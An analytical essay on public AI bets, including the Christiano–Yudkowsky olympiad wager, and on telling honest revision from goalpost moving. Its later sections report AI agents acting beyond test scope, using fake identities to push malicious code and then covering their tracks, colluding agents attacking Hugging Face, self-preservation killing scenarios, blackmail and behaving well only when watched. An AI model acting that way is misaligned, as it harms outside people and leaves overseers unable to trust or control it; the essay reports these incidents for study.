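The International Mathematical Olympiad is an annual contest for high-school students. Contestants get four and a half hours on each of two days to solve three problems, and solving four or five of the six is usually enough for a gold medal.

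Under the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022), Yudkowsky would win if an AI built before the contest reached gold-medal level in any year from 2022 to 2025, with the same time limits as people. Christiano gave this an 8% chance. Yudkowsky had said at least 16%, which Christiano treated as exactly 16% for scoring. Christiano also gave AI a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem, but Yudkowsky gave no figure for that.

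Christiano did not think the question had much to do with their deeper disagreement, since both men were optimistic about similar methods for proving theorems. They had considered more relevant questions, such as whether the world economy would double over a four-year period before AI ended the world. But Yudkowsky could hardly have won a bet on that until just before the world ended.

If AI won gold, Christiano expected to raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and his probability of a "hard takeoff", in which AI progress becomes very abrupt, from 30% to about 50%. He did not say what he would believe if AI failed, but his figures imply that failure should have lowered the 25% to 23.7% and the 30% to 28.3%.

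Christiano measured the credit in *bits*. One bit doubles the weight that an observer gives to one forecaster compared with the other:

Yudkowsky's credit if AI wins gold = log₂(0.16 / 0.08) = 1 bit

Christiano's credit if it does not = log₂(0.92 / 0.84) ≈ 0.13 bits

Someone who had trusted the two men equally would therefore trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano after a gold medal, or Christiano about 1.1 times as much as Yudkowsky if there was none. By his own probabilities, each man could expect the bet to provide only about a twentieth of a bit of evidence in his favor, so Christiano wanted more bets. He also conceded to a reader that observers might reasonably change their trust in either man very little, because neither had thought about the question for long.

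Yudkowsky could have won more by being bolder. A reader who put the chance at 30% would have earned 1.9 bits against Christiano.

### Did the result meet the terms?

In July 2025, language models from Google and OpenAI each scored 35 out of 42 points on the International Mathematical Olympiad, the threshold for gold. Both solved the first five problems and failed on the sixth. According to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), the olympiad's president confirmed Google's score. OpenAI, which had not joined the official grading, had three former medallists mark its model's proofs, as *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* (2025) recounts.

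People had started arguing about the terms months earlier. *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a play-money market on the bet, records one of the disputes. A trader thought Yudkowsky should win if a new model got gold on the 2024 problems without having seen them. Another replied that the AI had to exist before the contest. Yudkowsky had once spoken of the capability existing "by end of 2025", which gave the first trader some support.

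Christiano said he would judge by the 2025 olympiad alone, and he posted detailed rules on the market's page before the event. The AI had to answer enough problems correctly, with no partial credit. Its developers had to settle on the system before seeing the problems, and they couldn't make a hundred full attempts and report the best. Christiano would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible. He admitted that it would not be crazy for Yudkowsky to claim victory based on an attempt later in 2025, and said this would mean the two had been predicting different events.

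These rules covered most of the objections that people raised afterwards. The mathematician Terence Tao warned that scores depend heavily on the test conditions. A team of students would do much better, for example, if its leader let them work together and submitted only their best solutions. But Christiano's rules let a system try many approaches at once, as long as it chose among them automatically. Tao also declined to comment on results whose methods the companies had not disclosed in advance. OpenAI disclosed little about its method, but Yudkowsky needed only one system to succeed, and Google's result had been officially marked.

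*Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* still calls the outcome less than clear-cut, because Christiano had mainly doubted that AI would solve the hardest problem, which it didn't. He deserves some credit for that forecast, but it was separate from the bet. A reader commented under Christiano's post that the market resolved in Yudkowsky's favour "with Paul confirming".

It is harder to tell whether Christiano made the promised update. Yudkowsky had written on the market's page that he expected the two of them to work out how the debate had settled, and that he hoped they would write it up. They do not seem to have published such an account. Christiano had also said he would update somewhat less if AI won gold in only some of the years and never solved the hardest problem, and both conditions were met.

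Christiano's starting estimate had also changed. In an October 2023 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he gave a 40% chance that by 2040 AI would be able to build a Dyson sphere, a structure that captures a star's entire energy output. If he had reached 40% partly because AI was getting better at mathematics, he had made some of the update before the bet was over.

### How much the medal taught

Before the contest, Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* (2025) distinguished results that might generate hype from results that would reveal something new. Afterwards, Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) put the gold medals in the first group.

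The argument relies on difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, who rates the hardest problems 50. The five problems that the models solved were rated 5 to 25, and the sixth was rated 50. Google's Deep Think had already solved a problem rated 30 in May 2025, and its specialised AlphaProof system had solved one rated 40 in 2024. The models therefore had almost no chance to show a new ability. Only one other olympiad since 2000 had five problems rated 25 or below.

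In 2022 a former contestant, Daniel Paleka, warned Christiano that a specialised program might have scored 35 points on the 2015 problems by solving the five easiest, even if it was nowhere near able to solve the sixth, a combinatorics problem. In 2025, AI scored 35 points and failed on a combinatorics problem.

Epoch AI did see progress in reliability. Each model had only one chance to submit and produced five long proofs without a logical gap, although no program could check them. Others were impressed that OpenAI's model was, according to the company, a general one rather than a system built for mathematics.

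Epoch AI's argument is right for someone who had followed the field until June 2025, but Christiano made his forecast in 2021. The outcome carried 3.6 bits of surprise at his probability of 8%, but only 1.3 bits at the market's probability of about 40% shortly before the result. Nearly two-thirds of the surprise had therefore come before the contest, through results such as AlphaProof's silver-medal score in 2024, so people who waited for the bet to settle before changing their minds were late.

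### Paying, admitting and updating

Someone can honour a lost bet by paying the money, admitting the loss, or changing their mind as they promised. Christiano owed no money and admitted losing, but he has not clearly shown that he changed his mind as promised. The table compares his bet with others, listing first the side that expected faster progress.

| Bettors | Terms | Due | Outcome | Paid? | Did the loser change a wider view? |
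|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky v Christiano | AI wins olympiad gold; no money | July 2025 | Christiano conceded | Nothing due | Promised to; unclear |
| Tomás B. and Nathan Helm-Burger v Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu | AI reaches at least two of seven milestones; $500 v $500 and $1,500 v $500 | Start of 2026 and of 2030 | Barnett and Besiroglu conceded in 2023 | Yes | Barnett did, on pace |
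| Scott Alexander v Vitor | AI draws at least three of five complicated scenes; $100 | June 2025 | Alexander claimed victory | Unconfirmed | Unknown |
| A LessWrong member v Michael Vassar | AI wins olympiad gold; $500 each | "By 2026" | The 2025 result appears to meet the terms | Unconfirmed | Unknown |
| Miles Brundage v Gary Marcus | AI can do at least eight of ten tasks; $20,000 v $2,000, to charity | End of 2027 | Open | | |
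| Barnett v Bryan Caplan | AI gets an A on at least five of six of Caplan's exams | January 2029 | Open | | |
| Ray Kurzweil v Mitch Kapor | A computer passes a strict Turing test; $10,000 each, to charity | End of 2029 | Open | | |

The LessWrong member had also said in advance that if he lost the bet because AI failed to win gold, he would conclude that AI needed better ways to search for solutions more than bigger models. He won, so he did not have to draw that conclusion.

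### Two losers who paid early

Barnett is the clearest case of a bettor who lost, paid and changed his mind. *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* (Barnett and Besiroglu, April 2022) responded to a post that gave more than a 30% chance of extremely dangerous AI within three to seven years. Barnett and Besiroglu listed seven milestones, including olympiad gold, a score above 90% on the MATH set of competition problems, and a robot that could reliably wash dishes and put them away. They offered even odds that no more than one milestone would occur by the start of 2026, and 3 to 1 in their own favour on the same claim for 2030.

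Tomás B. took the first offer and Helm-Burger took the second. Helm-Burger could expect to profit only if he thought AI was more than 75% likely to reach at least two of the milestones by 2030.

Barnett conceded both bets in March 2023 and Besiroglu followed in December, years before either bet was due. One of the winners confirmed that both men had paid. Barnett conceded even though he did not think he had strictly lost yet. One milestone required more than 80% in each of the 57 subjects of an exam called MMLU, and GPT-4 had just averaged 86.4%, so it could still have missed the threshold in some subjects. The winner accepted the money but kept the option of returning it if events took an unexpected turn.

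Barnett wrote that his median date for AI that radically transforms the human condition had moved from about 2070 to 2047, and that his median date for AI that does very well on college exams had moved from about 2030 to 2025.

Barnett had already made this change three months before he conceded. In December 2022, he explained in *Updating my AI timelines* why he expected AI sooner. He had built a model whose median was 2037, and he thought he had underestimated both the returns from scaling AI up and how much companies might spend on it. He attributed the change to his own earlier ignorance, not to any major new ability in the latest models.

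The bet helped mainly by making him examine his own milestones. After a model improved sharply on MATH in mid-2022, he downloaded the problems and found that many required little more than putting numbers into a formula. He then noticed that he would lose the milestone about spending on computing power if the trend continued for another three and a half years. By the end he thought he had reasoned poorly about almost every milestone except the dishwashing robot.

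Similarly, Christiano raised his forecast within a week in 2021 after looking up past olympiad problems and medal cutoffs, although AI had made no progress in the meantime. Drafting a bet can therefore teach people something years before anyone wins it.

Barnett still rejected the claim that had provoked the bet. One reader argued that because he had lost so early, he should now accept that dangerous AI might arrive between 2025 and 2029. Barnett answered that impressive software could exist long before it transformed the world, since regulation or war might cause delays.

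His defence is stronger than it may sound, because he already thought he would probably lose the 2030 bet when he made it. If he put the chance of losing at 60%, his expected gain was still 0.4 × $1,500 − 0.6 × $500 = $300. Losing a bet on those terms is weak evidence against the beliefs that led him to make it. He has since moved towards his opponents on the pace of change by betting on explosive growth, but he still rejects the case for doom.

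### Claims of victory and bets still open

The winner of a bet can also claim victory before its terms are met. In June 2022 Scott Alexander, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, bet a commenter called Vitor that AI would soon be able to draw scenes with several linked details, such as a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder holding a key in its beak. Alexander would win if the best image generator, given ten tries at each of five scenes, got every detail right at least once for three of them.

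Three months later, Alexander announced on his blog that he had won. His evidence was a set of pictures from a Google model that did not draw people, so they showed robots instead. Readers objected and he withdrew the claim. He claimed victory again in July 2025, using pictures by OpenAI's GPT-4o. He was right about where the technology was heading, but his first announcement is a good reason to have an independent judge decide such bets.

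Caplan may also lose his exam bet. In January 2023 ChatGPT got a D on his labour economics midterm, and he bet Barnett that no AI would get an A on at least five of six of his exams by the end of January 2029. GPT-4 got an A on the same midterm within about two months, which Caplan admitted surprised him. In early 2025, related markets listed on Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* put Caplan's chance of winning at 7% and that of Kurzweil's side in the Turing test bet at 64%.

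Caplan nevertheless went on to bet against explosive growth. He could pay Barnett and admit the loss in full, yet have no reason to abandon his wider view, because AI could pass every economics exam and still take decades to change the economy.

Marcus agreed his bet with Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, in December 2024. The ten tasks range from understanding a new film to writing Pulitzer-quality books and making Nobel-quality discoveries. Brundage needs about a 91% chance of winning to break even. Marcus wins whether AI can do seven of the tasks by the end of 2027 or none, though the world would look very different in each case, so observers will learn more from which tasks AI has completed than from who pays.

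### Paying without changing one's mind

In 1980 the economist Julian Simon bet the biologist Paul Ehrlich that natural resources would not become scarcer as the population grew. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose five metals and notionally bought $200 worth of each. If the total price after inflation rose by 1990, Simon would pay them the increase, and if it fell, they would pay him the decrease. The world's population grew by about 800 million, but the metals became much cheaper, and Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07. He did not change his mind about overpopulation, and compared Simon to a man who jumps off the Empire State Building and says as he passes the tenth floor that all is well so far. Economists later gave Ehrlich a better excuse by calculating that he would have won most ten-year bets of this kind between 1900 and 2008. But he had agreed to the metals and the dates, and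 Simon's win was still some evidence against him.

### What a selected record can show

In all four AI bets with a settled or apparent result, the side that expected faster progress came out ahead, but that doesn't mean this side nearly always wins. In 1968 the chess master David Levy bet the computer scientist John McCarthy that no program would beat him in a match within ten years, and Levy won.

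The early results of bets with long deadlines also favour the fast side, because it can win as soon as the event happens, while the slow side has to wait until the deadline. Suppose people make 20 bets in 2023 about different events that may happen by the end of 2033, and ten of the events happen, one each year from 2024 to 2033. At the end of 2028, the fast side has won all five settled bets, although the final score will be ten to ten.

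This can't fully explain the four results, because three of those bets, and half of the offer by Barnett and Besiroglu, had deadlines that have passed or are about to. The results are evidence that some well-informed people underestimated AI. But all four depend on the same rapid progress in language and image models, so they aren't four independent successes.

Publicity distorts the record further. People are more likely to write about bets they won, and readers are more likely to share surprising results. If each side wins half the bets, but people publicise 60% of the fast side's wins and 20% of the slow side's, the fast side will seem to win three-quarters of the time. Surveys avoid this problem because they score everyone who answered. In the AI Digest survey that Epoch AI analysed, those who expected AI to overtake people soon were about as accurate as those who expected it later.

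The same bias affects any estimate of how often losers pay or change their minds. Barnett conceded years early and published a list of his own mistakes, which is unusual enough to attract attention. Few people would hear about a loser who quietly forgot a $100 bet. These cases show that some people pay promptly and revise their beliefs in public, but not how common that is. To find out, someone would have to record bets when people make them, as LessWrong's registry tries to do, and then check whether each one was paid when it fell due and whether the loser changed their mind.

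## Judging reinterpretation when an expected sign appears

Paul Ehrlich paid Julian Simon in full after losing their bet, but he kept his earlier beliefs. Losing a bet doesn't oblige anyone to give up a theory, and people can have good reasons to reinterpret a result after seeing it. Reinterpretation can also be *goalpost moving*, which means changing what would count as evidence after the evidence has come in. Outsiders can't easily tell goalpost moving from justified reinterpretation, since both involve explaining why a result doesn't mean what it seemed to mean.

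### Four questions to ask

Anyone judging a new reading of a result can ask:

1. What exactly did the person say beforehand? The answer should come from a dated text, not from memory or from an opponent's summary.
2. Did the result meet the terms of that statement?
3. Was the new reading available beforehand, and did anyone on that side offer it?
4. If the opposite had happened, would the person have claimed that as support too?

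Ehrlich lost on terms he had accepted, and the excuse that he had picked an unlucky decade came only afterwards. If he had won, he would hardly have said it was because he picked a lucky one.

A reinterpretation of a result can be correct even when the result should lower confidence in the theory being defended. Suppose a pessimist is 80% confident in a theory that agents in a trial will certainly grab computing power unless they recognise the trial as a test. A rival theory gives a 60% chance that they won't grab any. The agents don't grab any, and the pessimist says that they recognised the test. If the pessimist would have given that only a 10% chance beforehand, the result favours the rival theory by 6 to 1, and the pessimist's confidence should fall to 40%. If the pessimist would have given it a 50% chance, confidence should fall only to 77%. But grabbing would then have favoured the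 pessimist's theory by only 1.25 to 1, compared with 2.25 to 1 under the 10% estimate.

People who revise their views honestly therefore usually become less confident in them. Someone who adds an explanation after the sign appears but stays just as confident has probably changed the standard for judging their view, even if the explanation is correct.

### Alien drives or human drives

Yudkowsky and Soares list six cases of AI misbehaviour that they say "look just like what the 'alien drives' theory predicts". Besides the blackmail, the cheating and "MechaHitler", they include models choosing to kill a person to preserve themselves in a scenario Anthropic constructed, ChatGPT flattering users after an update, and chatbots driving people to delusion and suicide. Barnett and colleagues, who co-founded the AI company Mechanize, answer that every case fits human drives better than alien ones,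 and that such behaviour is rare.

Neither side can point to a dated prediction of these incidents. Barnett and colleagues complain that their opponents foresaw neither language models nor how easy it would be to make AI this capable friendly, and then declared that their theories had been compatible with the evidence all along. But Barnett and colleagues cite no earlier forecast of their own that AI would have human vices. Stephen Omohundro's 2008 argument about power-seeking comes closest to a successful prediction, because the self-preservation cases fit it. That argument applies equally to an AI with human drives, so it doesn't help to show that the drives are alien.

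Barnett and colleagues also get an earlier statement wrong when they say the theory would "most naturally predict" that people would catch today's AI systems plotting to kill everyone. But Yudkowsky and Soares write in their book that an AI with bad motives might behave well while it is weak. S.K., in a point-by-point reply to the essay, notes that no existing model could take over or survive without people, so it would gain nothing by destroying them.

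Both sides do poorly on the fourth question. Yudkowsky and Soares count misbehaviour as support, but say that friendly talk is "just not very much evidence" about what an AI is like inside. These two positions can be consistent. If an incident has a 5% chance under their theory and 1% under the alternative, seeing it favours their theory by 5 to 1, while not seeing it favours the alternative by only 1.04 to 1. But on those figures the incident was unlikely even under their theory, so they can't also present it as what the theory led them to expect.

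The list is also weak evidence because people use these systems on an enormous scale. Suppose there are ten million conversations a day, and one theory implies an outrageous incident in every million conversations while the other implies one in every ten million. The chance of at least one incident in a day is over 99.99% under the first theory and 63% under the second. Over a week, it is practically 100% under both. A collection of incidents therefore can't distinguish the theories, although the rate of incidents could. For the same reason, the rarity of misbehaviour is little evidence for Barnett and colleagues' view unless someone had forecast a different rate.

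Barnett and colleagues' own theory can accommodate a very wide range of behaviour, because people are capable of kindness, flattery, blackmail and murder. Behaviour with no human parallel would count against it. S.K. gives the example of GPT-4o's preoccupation with spirals, which S.K. says some Claude models shared. Barnett and colleagues had already set aside strange behaviour under jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards. They argued that future AI systems won't be used in settings where somebody is choosing inputs to break them. S.K. replies that Grok's "MechaHitler" episode involved no jailbreak. Its developer, xAI, had allegedly instructed Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims.

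Other replies question whether the distinction matters. One commenter on the essay said a human who became superintelligent would also be dangerous. S.K. says that if AI systems have human drives, aligning them might be no easier than it would have been to keep Germans from embracing Nazism. Barnett and colleagues had anticipated a similar objection. They argue that since Yudkowsky and Soares seem to favour enhancing human intelligence, the two should be equally willing to accept AI that is morally similar to people. S.K. answers that enhanced humans would keep most human instincts and would have to cooperate to do much harm.

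Another commenter argued that the optimists' position is unfalsifiable too. If a dangerous behaviour hasn't appeared, optimists say there is no evidence for it, and if researchers produce it in an experiment, they call the experiment artificial. It is fair to ask the optimists the fourth question here, and they could answer it by saying in advance which experiment would be realistic enough.

Neither side had said in advance what would count as evidence against its view, so neither changed its criteria afterwards. The incidents should have shifted few people's views on whether AI has alien or human drives. Before a new model comes out, each side could list the kinds of misbehaviour it expects and how often, including some that both agree no person would engage in.

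### The attack on a real software project

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how well models could hack. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the company's model Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the usual cyber safeguards were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went outside the scope of the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations.

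Stokel-Walker describes the worst run in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, published in August. The agent researched the maintainers of a real open-source project, invented online identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve malicious code. When someone challenged it, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered coming back under a new name. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI (2026) says the incident caused no real-world harm.

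AISI and Anthropic published separate analyses of the model's behaviour on 23 October. In AISI's analysis, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the test in simulation. Mythos 5 frequently used invalid justifications to conclude that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar but less pronounced results in models from other companies. Arghire (2026) reports in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* that Anthropic also judged the behaviour severe.

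People had already drawn opposite conclusions by then. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, told Stokel-Walker: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." She saw an old problem, a system finding a shortcut its designers didn't intend, and thought that talk of AI "going rogue" hid the human decisions behind the incident. Moody (2026) likewise calls the phrase an unhelpful anthropomorphism in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, was more worried. He noted that companies have billions of dollars at stake in preventing such behaviour and still can't. A year after their book came out, Yudkowsky and Soares listed the incident among the year's alarming events.

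Few of these people had committed to a test that the incident could settle. The 2023 study's question about evaluators, for example, required AI to be able to copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown, so the incident would not have resolved it. The details also matter for the second question. Moody counts the incident among three in which agents evaded containment, but the agents in this one hadn't broken out of anything, because AISI had given them internet access.

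Mitchell's and Hobbhahn's readings both pass the third question, since researchers had known about unintended shortcuts for years and Omohundro's argument was nearly two decades old. But Mitchell's explanation is incomplete. In AISI's tests, Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), while the other six models did so in only 1 of their combined 79 (about 1%). If the permissive set-up were the whole explanation, the rates should have been closer, unless the set-up differed between models, which is possible because some of the prompts contained mistakes. Stokel-Walker also reports that agents sometimes exceeded their instructions even when they could have finished the task as intended.

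The October findings ruled out one reassuring explanation, that Mythos 5 attacked only because it sincerely believed everyone was part of a simulation. They don't show whether it was looking for a shortcut or had a more general tendency to seek power. Someone who thinks it was looking for a shortcut should now worry more about shortcuts, given how far this one went.

The fourth question matters most for what happened afterwards. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), newer models behaved better, and AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this is because training improved or because the models knew they were being tested. If an optimist blames every bad result on the set-up and credits every good one to training, no result can count against the optimist's view. The same is true of a pessimist who blames every bad result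 on the model's motives and attributes every good one to test awareness.

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even if the model thinks it is in a simulation. Someone can reasonably accept that and also distrust good behaviour in a test, because a model that expects to be watched has a reason to behave well. But anyone who holds both views should expect tests to reassure them only a little, and shouldn't cite a bad result as a surprise.

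A larger incident that summer produced a better example of revision. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, called the details "exactly what has been predicted", though he added that they matched on more levels than he had considered possible, which is a kind of surprise. Ajeya Cotra helped to investigate the attack and has long taken such dangers seriously, yet *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) lists five things she had been "very wrong" about. For instance, she had assumed that a few agents had escaped separately, when in fact 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had found a way to communicate, and 700 of them had joined in the attack. Her account is more informative than Mowshowitz's because it tells readers what she had believed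 before.

### Sceptics of rapid change after the gains of 2026

The third case concerns Narayanan and Kapoor, who now write with Rishi Bommasani. AI improved very quickly in 2026, and in November the three announced that they consider advanced AI "transformative" and take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research. A reader might suspect them of quietly joining the other side, and can check this against their earlier texts.

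| Subject | 2025 | November 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of AI's effects | Comparable to electricity and the internet | A "transformative general-purpose technology" | None |
| What limits the pace | People, organisations and laws | The same | None |
| Progress in AI's abilities | May continue rapidly without upsetting the thesis | Expected to continue quickly | Little |
| Self-improvement | "Nowhere close", and barely discussed | First item on the research agenda | Much more attention |
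| Main defence | Resilience | Many defences, with resilience at the centre | Little |

The word "transformative" is consistent with the original essay. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* says near the beginning that even transformative technologies such as electricity are "normal" in its sense. The distinction between tasks with checkable answers and open-ended work also predates the new results. Narayanan relied on it in 2025 when he told Cotra that transfer from code and games to messy real-world work would count against his view. Kapoor and colleagues now use the same distinction to interpret new results, reporting a "growing chasm" between the two kinds of task.

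The authors have changed their position most on self-improvement. In 2025, AI as Normal Technology described AI researchers as "nowhere close" to it. The new essay says that agents can't "yet" do open-ended research, and the authors promise to keep testing them. The two positions are compatible, and the 2025 text had already proposed measuring progress towards self-improvement. But the change in wording probably means the authors now think it could happen sooner than they did in 2025. Since they gave no probability either time, nobody can tell how much their estimate changed.

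They do well on one form of the fourth question. If a breakthrough isn't evidence against their view, a disappointment can't be evidence for it, and in 2025 they accepted both claims.

They are less consistent about how people use AI. To show how slowly people adopt new abilities, they cited the low use of "thinking" models in ChatGPT. Almost a year after these models were introduced, fewer than 1% of users used one on any given day. Then GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically, and use rose dramatically. They interpreted the rise as a sign that companies were doing the hard work of turning models into products, so they counted both the low figure and the jump as support for their thesis. They can fairly say that OpenAI changed a default and users didn't change their habits. But if one update can remove a barrier, that barrier is poor evidence that adoption will be delayed by decades.

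Their prediction about forecasting elections also needs to be more precise before anyone scores it. They let the human forecasters use "simple automated tools" and count skill with tools, including AI, as part of human ability. If the human team may use the AI system it is competing against, it can almost always match that system. A list of permitted tools would fix this.

The events of 2026 challenge their claim about safety more than their other claims. In 2025 they wrote that controlling AI without aligning it "doesn't even seem particularly hard". They could reply that AISI had no system built to monitor its test live, so the July incident shows only what happens without proper controls. That reply is consistent with what they have always said about where safety comes from. But they would surely have counted a summer without incidents as evidence for their claim, so 700 agents attacking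 another company should count somewhat against it.

### Has the burden of proof shifted?

Stefan Schubert, who says he has some conservative instincts about evidence, argued in 2026 that the sceptics' own standards now count against them. They used to dismiss predictions of human-level AI within a few decades as armchair speculation and ask for clear empirical trends, which now exist. The length of task that AI can complete has been doubling every few months, and AI companies' revenue has also been growing very quickly. Schubert thinks revenue is the most telling measure because it depends least on theory. Very long timelines would require this growth to slow dramatically, so he places the burden of proof on those who expect a slowdown, though he accepts that one might happen.

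Schubert's critics answered that extrapolating a trend is only as reliable as the explanation for why it would continue. One of them calculated that Anthropic's annualised revenue had risen 300-fold in three years, to $30 billion. Another three years at that rate would take it to $9 trillion, and three more to $2.7 quadrillion, or 24 times world output. Growth must therefore slow at some point, and revenue alone can't show whether that will happen before or after AI transforms the economy. One of Schubert's defenders replied that nobody needs to extrapolate that far, because a few trillion dollars of revenue, still growing fast, would already be strong evidence.

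Schubert passes the first question, since sceptics did ask for trends, but he has more trouble with the fourth. Cautious people also respect surveys of experts, and the economists whom Karger and colleagues surveyed expected growth of only 3.5% a year even if AI advances rapidly. Schubert gives this less weight because he thinks the economists haven't thought much about the issue. A reader objected that the survey seems to have selected economists who work on AI's effects. It is fair to ask whether Schubert would have discounted their views if they had predicted explosive growth.

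The same test applies to the sceptics. One commenter gave them credit for mostly changing their minds, or at least for claiming that they had never believed in long timelines. Only changing their minds counts as a revision. If a sceptic claims never to have believed in long timelines, their earlier writing should show whether that is true.

"Burden of proof" is a poor term for a dispute like this, because people can't use it to work out what to believe or how much to change their minds. The critic who did the arithmetic more usefully suggested a $20 charity bet on whether Anthropic's annualised revenue would reach $200 billion by June 2027.

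In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews makes a related argument for giving much more weight to the people who took AI seriously early. As a journalist in 2015, he attended a conference on effective altruism and wrote an article worrying that speculation about AI was distracting the movement from poverty and animal welfare. He distrusted anything that sounded like futurism, and assumed that if the matter were serious, computer scientists, banks and insurers would be preparing for it. He now says it is "extremely, extremely obvious" that he was wrong. As evidence that the early believers deserve more weight, he cites accurate forecasts for 2025 by Cotra and Peter Wildeford, and Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 projection of $520 billion of AI infrastructure investment in 2026, when the actual figure was heading for $650–700 billion.

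This is close to a model of honest revision. Matthews identifies the old statement, says what was wrong with it, explains which habits of thought misled him, and says what he still doubts. He used to dismiss predictions of 30% annual growth outright, and now regards them with "extreme skepticism" but is willing to listen.

His argument for trust has limits, though. He works for the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, which funds AI safety work, and he chose his examples after seeing who had been right. He also mentions an earlier group of futurists, the Extropians, whose similar speculation went badly wrong. Being right about a technology also doesn't make someone right about its effects. AI as Normal Technology points out that Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 predictions for the years to 2026 were very accurate about AI but mostly wrong about its impact on society, as Kokotajlo has conceded.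 A sceptic could therefore gain much more trust in this community's forecasts of what models will be able to do next year than in its forecasts of whether they will cause a catastrophe.

### Fixing the readings in advance

Most of these arguments would have been shorter if people had written down beforehand what each possible result would mean. The template for warning signs in an earlier section specifies the event and each side's probabilities. A record of *intended readings* adds an agreed interpretation of every outcome, including those that neither side may count as evidence for its view.

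The dispute over why newer models behave better is a good place to try this. Testers could run the same scenario in two versions, one that is obviously a test and one rebuilt from records of real work. These forecasts are invented:

| Result for the new model | Credits training | Credits test awareness | Agreed reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rarely attacks in either version | 70% | 35% | Favours training, 2 to 1 |
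| Attacks often only in the realistic version | 15% | 50% | Favours awareness, 3.3 to 1 |
| Any other result | 15% | 15% | Favours neither |

The last row includes a model that attacks often in both versions. By both sides' own figures, that result would not be evidence for either explanation, though it would be alarming and both sides would be tempted to claim it. The 35% in the first row already includes the chance that the new model would see through the realistic version too.

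Before the trial starts, the two sides also need to agree on a judge, who will decide whether the terms were met and whether a proposed reading was in the record. The judge should be able to cancel a result, because tests do go wrong, as AISI's faulty prompts show. To prevent either side from using this to avoid a result it dislikes, the judge could rule on a description of the fault that leaves out which side the result favoured. As a useful second check, two organisations can analyse the same incident separately and publish on the same day, as AISI and Anthropic did, so that neither can adjust its account after reading the other's.

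Finally, the record should include a date for a public review, to be held whether or not anything dramatic has happened. Without a set date, people tend to look back when events have gone their way. Yudkowsky and Soares marked their book's first anniversary by considering how it had aged, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their tests of AI research regularly. Either would be more informative if opponents had helped choose the questions a year earlier. At the review, each person would publish their old probability, their new one and the reason for any difference. They could also add new readings to the record, but these would apply only to results nobody had seen yet.
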